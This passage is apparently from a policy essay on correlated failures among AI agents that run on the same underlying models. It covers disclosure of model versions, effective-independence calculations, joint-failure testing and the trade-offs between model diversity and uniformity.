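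Regulators could start by requiring vendors to disclose which model and version each agent runs on. Otherwise, a buyer can't know whether two products are independent. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and regulators could add underlying models to such registers. The information would need regular updates, since vendors change models often and may use several in one product.

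Regulators could then monitor concentration, but market shares alone would make a market look more varied than it is. Suppose three models from different developers each run a third of all agents, and copies of the same model err identically. If the different models' errors were unrelated, a very large number of agents would be equivalent to three independent ones. If those errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average correlation between two randomly chosen agents is 0.6, and the same agents are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

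Tests of joint failure are more direct. A firm can give all its agents the same cases from its own work, containing known faults, and count the faults that all of them miss. It should then repeat the test with a misleading document that all the agents can read. Reid and colleagues recommend increasing agents' exposure to real consequences in stages, with simulations and deliberate attempts to make them fail.

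Such tests can't prove that joint failure is extremely rare. If a firm sees none in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

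Who can make agents more independent depends on who controls them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems where several organisations have agreed to common rules, and the open internet. A firm can test and replace its own agents. An online marketplace could require participants to disclose which models their agents run on before they join. On the open internet no single body sets the rules, so a firm may not know which model runs the agent it is dealing with.

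### The case for using the same model

Variety can also make failures more likely. Suppose a firm has three agents, each with a 10% chance of failing.

| | Independent agents | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 10% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 10% |

The first row matters when the agents check the same invoice and one success is enough. The second matters when each agent holds confidential data and a thief needs to fool only one of them. A firm with three different models would be safer in the first case and more exposed in the second.

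The best model may also be better than a varied group. On Kohli's second task, the best model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the vote of all nine. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, every OpenAI Codex program that passed the first screening also passed all of the million tests, so three Codex programs would have done better than most mixed groups. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a different task might have favoured a different developer. But it would be a mistake to add a clearly worse model only because it is different.

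A shared model is easier to repair, and researchers who study it can help all its users at once. But a faulty update can spread to everyone the same way a correction does, so developers should release changes to a small share of users first. Correcting every copy also does little good if the harm happened everywhere before anyone noticed.

A market with more developers may include more careless ones. If each of ten developers has an independent 2% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. If each serves a tenth of the market, the expected number of affected users is the same as if one such developer served everyone. Fewer, more careful developers are therefore preferable if one dangerous model anywhere could cause a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, while more developers are preferable if the disaster would come from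 most of the world's agents failing on the same day.
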